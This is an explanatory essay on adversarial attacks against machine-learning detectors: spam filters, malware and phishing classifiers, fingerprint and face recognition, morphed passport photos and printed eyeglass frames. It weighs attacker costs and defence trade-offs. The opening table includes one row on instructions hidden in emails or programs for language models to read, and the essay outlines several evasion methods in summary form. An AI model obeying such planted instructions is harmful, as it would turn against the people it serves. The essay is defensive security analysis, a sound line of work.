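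| Fake fingerprints | the object on the scanner | ridges that match the victim's | accepted or rejected | materials, work and the risk of arrest | a rightful user locked out | the detector can change, the finger cannot |
| Morphed photographs | the picture in the application | a likeness to two people | the official's decision, then the gate's | an accomplice and the risk of arrest | a traveller stopped | up to ten years |
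| Injected video | the video that reaches the bank | a match to the victim's document | accepted or rejected | low once the software exists | a customer turned away | a software update |
| Instructions to language models | text in the email or program | text the model can read, plus the offer or the code | often none | almost nothing | an email or file held for review | hours for text cleaning, longer for a new model |

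In most of these cases, the attacker has to leave something intact, which limits what he can change. A malware author can add any amount of unused text around working code, while a morph has to resemble two people. Evidence from the part the attacker has to preserve, such as the conserved features of a malicious PDF, tends to stay useful longest.

Feedback matters most when an attacker can try many times at little risk. A spammer can send thousands of test messages, but someone who applies for a passport with a morphed photo gets one answer and risks arrest. These limits give less protection if the attacker can practise elsewhere, for instance on a scanner he has bought.

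The cases differ most in how quickly defenders can repair the damage. If a criminal copies a bank customer's fingerprint from a glass, the customer cannot replace the finger, and the copy may work on every other system where they use it. Designers should therefore assume that attackers can copy the ridge pattern, and rely on the fake-fingerprint detector, which they can update. A passport office can cancel a passport with a morphed photo, but only after someone discovers the morph.

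### What real attackers do

Many research attacks compute a gradient, which measures how much a small change to each part of the input would move the classifier's score. The attacker then changes the parts that affect the score most. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that criminals mostly use simpler methods.

A search of a public database of over 1,600 reports of AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since victims may not notice an evasion or report it.

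The better evidence comes from a security company's phishing detector, which compares pictures of web pages with the logos and layouts of known brands. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages connected with the 40 most imitated websites. Two researchers examined about half of these, stopping when they had found 100 that looked like possible attempts to confuse the detector. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23), cropping (20) and leaving out the name (16). None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and criminals have used similar ones against text recognition for decades.

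However, a blurred logo does not show how the attacker chose the blur. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their 2023 conference slides about whether real attackers compute gradients. The sample also contained only pages about which the detector was unsure, so it would have excluded any page that an attack had made the detector confident was harmless. A good computed attack would aim to produce that confidence.

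*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this observation for programs that watch network traffic for intrusions, stating that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients against them. It adds that outsiders cannot see inside such a system and are not meant to query it. That argument is weaker for an antivirus product that anyone can install and study.

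Cost is one explanation. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable pattern. If simpler attacks already get through, a criminal has little reason to pay for anything better. Researchers have had other priorities. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 63% ran their tests on images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusions.

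### Eyeglass frames designed by computer

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) showed that a computed attack can work in the physical world. They printed coloured patterns on eyeglass frames so that a face recognition network would misidentify the wearer as someone else.

Their program started with single-colour frames and about 30 photographs of the wearer. It calculated how each point on the frames should change to raise the network's score for the target, changed the colours slightly, and repeated this up to 300 times. It also favoured printable colours and smooth patterns, because a camera would not capture very fine detail. The calculation took up to 4.4 hours on a laptop, and printing a pair cost about $0.22.

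Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of a camera. They tested two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. When the goal was only to avoid recognition, the networks misidentified the wearer in 80% to 100% of the pictures. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. Of six pairings of wearer and target, two succeeded every time, two 88% of the time and two 16% of the time. When the networks accepted only confident matches, two pairings still succeeded every time, but two never did.

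These attackers knew every weight in the networks and took their pictures at a fixed distance in a room without windows. In a separate test on the commercial service Face++, the team could see only its answers and used trial and error instead of gradients. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pairing, but the team used edited digital pictures and did not try printed frames. Sharif and colleagues' *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019) reports frames that were more robust and less conspicuous.

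A criminal usually has a simpler option, such as a mask or a photograph of the victim. Sharif and colleagues note that liveness tests can stop most of these attacks. The glasses may pass such a test because they sit on a living face, although the team did not try this. As liveness tests get better at catching masks and screens, the glasses become more attractive to criminals. The methods criminals used in 2022 therefore partly reflect the defences in use at the time.

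This is one reason to study attacks that nobody has used yet. Such research can also give defenders time to prepare. Ferrara and colleagues described face morphing in 2014, four years before the press reported a German passport with a morphed photograph. A government that started taking passport photographs itself in those years would have removed the vulnerability, though the paper may also have given someone the idea for the attack.

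An attacker who can't use gradients to find a weakness quickly may still find it with slower methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes, keep the best and continue from there, much as EvadeML did with PDFs. But preparing for a powerful attacker helps only if the designer is right about what the attacker can change. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training a malware detector on altered pixels did not consistently protect it against altered programs.

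### What a spammer can afford

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how much money spam makes. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to point to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy showed an error message at the checkout, and the researchers counted each visitor who got that far as a sale.

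| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails sent out over 26 days | 347.6 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

The purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million emails. Paying someone else to send spam usually cost a little under $80 per million, ten times as much, so Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were advertising for themselves. They had handled only about 1.5% of the network, and from this they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign took in about $7,000 a day. They also warned against generalizing from one campaign with 28 sales to all spam.

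With returns this low, a spammer cannot spend even a thousandth of a cent on disguising each email, but he can afford to work out one disguise and use it millions of times. In Lowd and Meek's experiment, finding the best words to get past naive Bayes took 61,982 test messages, which would cost about $5 at Storm-era prices. Ten million emails would earn about $79 at Storm's rate, so the search could pay for itself even if the spammer had to repeat it after every retraining. The search would lose money against a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts, because one email to each would earn less than a cent.

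The passengers in the Slovenian morphing cases paid 15,000 to 30,000 euros each, enough for hours of careful retouching. A fraudster who wants a company to transfer a large sum can likewise spend time writing a separate email to each victim. Making each attempt take slightly more money or effort therefore works well against bulk spam but poorly against targeted fraud.

### Design rules and what they cost

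A designer should rely on evidence that is hard to fake. Anyone can add an innocent word to an email, but signing it as a bank requires the bank's secret key. But honest people may lack such evidence too. A new business has no sending history, so its first emails may end up in the junk folder. For passports, the best way to apply this rule is to photograph applicants under supervision, which requires staff time and travel but leaves much less for a morph detector to do. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) make a similar point in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a survey of attacks on machine learning. They note that making a model robust tends to reduce its accuracy, and that other design choices may make robustness unnecessary.

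No single feature should be able to decide the result. Lowd and Meek's more accurate filter became harder to beat when they retrained it to prefer smaller weights. Monotonic malware detectors go further and ignore evidence that a file is harmless, but they have usually detected less malware. In a system that checks two biometric traits, an excellent fingerprint score can outweigh a poor face score. The designer can prevent this by requiring each trait to pass separately. If each check accepts 95% of rightful users and the errors are independent, requiring both accepts about 90%.

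Several checks help most when they fail on different inputs. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% when the misses are independent, and 10% when both miss the same attacks. A liveness test and a face matcher that examine the same injected video miss nearly the same attacks. Facebook's spam defences, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, use more varied evidence. They look for signs that a program is operating the account, check whether the account is fake or stolen, compare its behaviour with that of ordinary users, and finally classify the content of the post. However, false alarms from several checks add up, as in the Homeland Security evaluation of combined identity checks.

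The defender should also limit feedback and retries. When Facebook blocks a spammer, he usually cannot tell which layer caught him, and the same post may get a different response next time. Retry limits work best against automated searches. In a 2021 contest, teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors that each returned a score. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. A limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped only the last team, whose attack was probably automated. The team with 608 queries was one person who relied on expertise and finished on day 12. Withholding feedback also harms honest users, who do not learn why the system blocked them or how to fix the problem.

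Data should be checked before a system learns from it. For a spam filter, this can mean limiting how much one user can contribute and testing whether a new batch makes the filter worse, as Nelson and colleagues did. These checks take time and computing power, and they can remove legitimate but unusual mail, which the filter may most need to learn about.

Finally, the defender needs a quick way to correct mistakes. Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct its false alarms in March 2013. Keeping the previous version ready lets the defender undo a bad update. People should review the cases where an error would do the most harm, but they cannot review everything. If a detector raises 1,000 false alarms a day and each takes two minutes to review, that is about 33 hours of work a day, or more than four full-time jobs.

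### Where the rules conflict

If designers keep a system's details secret, outside experts can't check them for mistakes that the designers missed, like those Xu and colleagues found in Hidost. But publishing the details also helps attackers. PDFrate's designers had disclosed about two thirds of its features, and that was enough to evade it.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key can be the secret part because its owner can easily replace it. A spam filter's weights are a little like a key, since retraining replaces them, though the new filter usually resembles the old one. A company can keep its current weights and thresholds private, publish the general design, and pay outsiders to attack the complete system. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend such rewards, and Facebook has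 published a description of its layers.

Secrecy should never be the main defence, partly because an attacker may be able to get the secret without querying the model. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that it is easier to steal a model by breaking into its owner's computer. Cylance's customers had a copy of the model on their own machines, so Skylight did not have to break in.

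Stricter thresholds turn away more rightful users. At a normal threshold, Sharif and colleagues' network for recognizing 143 people wrongly accepted 0.4% of ordinary impostors and correctly accepted 92% of rightful attempts. A threshold strict enough to reject every ordinary impostor in the test accepted only 41% of rightful attempts. If 1% of 100,000 attempts came from impostors, the stricter setting would stop four more of them and turn away about 50,000 more rightful attempts. Few operators would accept this, and the rejections would fall more heavily on some groups. Older people do worse on some liveness tests, and people with worn fingertips do worse on fingerprint scanners.

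It is usually better to keep the threshold moderate and offer people who fail another route, such as visiting a branch. That route has to be about as secure as the face check, or an impostor will fail the check on purpose and try to persuade an employee instead.

Frequent retraining helps a detector keep up with attackers, and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors that keep changing. However, each round of retraining can also bring in poisoned data that attackers have supplied.

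One compromise is to add narrow rules quickly and change the learned model more slowly. Within hours of a new attack, the defender can add a rule that blocks, for example, one file or one link. The model changes later, after someone has checked the new data. Attackers can manipulate narrow rules too, as the crafted files of 2013 did when they made antivirus products block harmless programs. To limit the harm from a bad rule, the defender can test each rule on known good files and have it expire after a few days unless a person confirms it. Bad training data are harder to trace and can affect decisions about many other inputs.

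### Anticipating attacks or reacting to them

Biggio and Roli recommend simulating attacks before releasing a system and building defences against any that would have a relevant impact. Apruzzese and colleagues add that the designer should consider how likely an attack is, what it would cost the attacker, and what the defence would cost. A harmful attack that nobody is likely to use may not be worth defending against.

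The case for reacting to observed attacks is that they are certainly happening and money is limited. Suppose a company can afford to fix only one of two problems. An attack it already sees costs it $100,000 a year, and an attack that researchers have described would cost $1 million but has a 2% chance of happening this year. The expected loss from the second is $20,000, so the company should fix the first. If the chance were 20%, the expected loss would be $200,000 and the company should fix the second. Nobody can measure this probability well for an attack without a history, so people who agree on the technical facts can still disagree about priorities.

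Reacting to attacks as they appear also avoids building defences against attacks that never come. A designer who tries to anticipate every attack will still miss some, as spam filter designers missed image spam, and the extra defences may make the system less accurate on ordinary inputs.

How long the defender can afford to wait depends mainly on the speed of repair. If a weakness does about the same harm each day, the total harm from waiting is:

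harm per day × (days until someone notices + days until the repair takes effect)

Spam filter failures are noticed and fixed quickly, because users complain the same morning and the next version can be ready within a week. For passports, both steps can take very long. A successful morph leaves no record, and even if someone noticed the problem at once, the repair could take ten years because a passport may stay valid that long. Fingerprint scanners and identity-check apps fall in between, since the supplier can update the software but customers can't change their faces and fingers.

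An email provider can therefore spend most of its effort on noticing new attacks and retraining safely, and test some likely attacks before release. A passport office should do most of its work in advance, even against attacks that nobody has yet seen at a border. So should any company about to enrol millions of fingerprints, because changing its plans after enrolment would cost much more.
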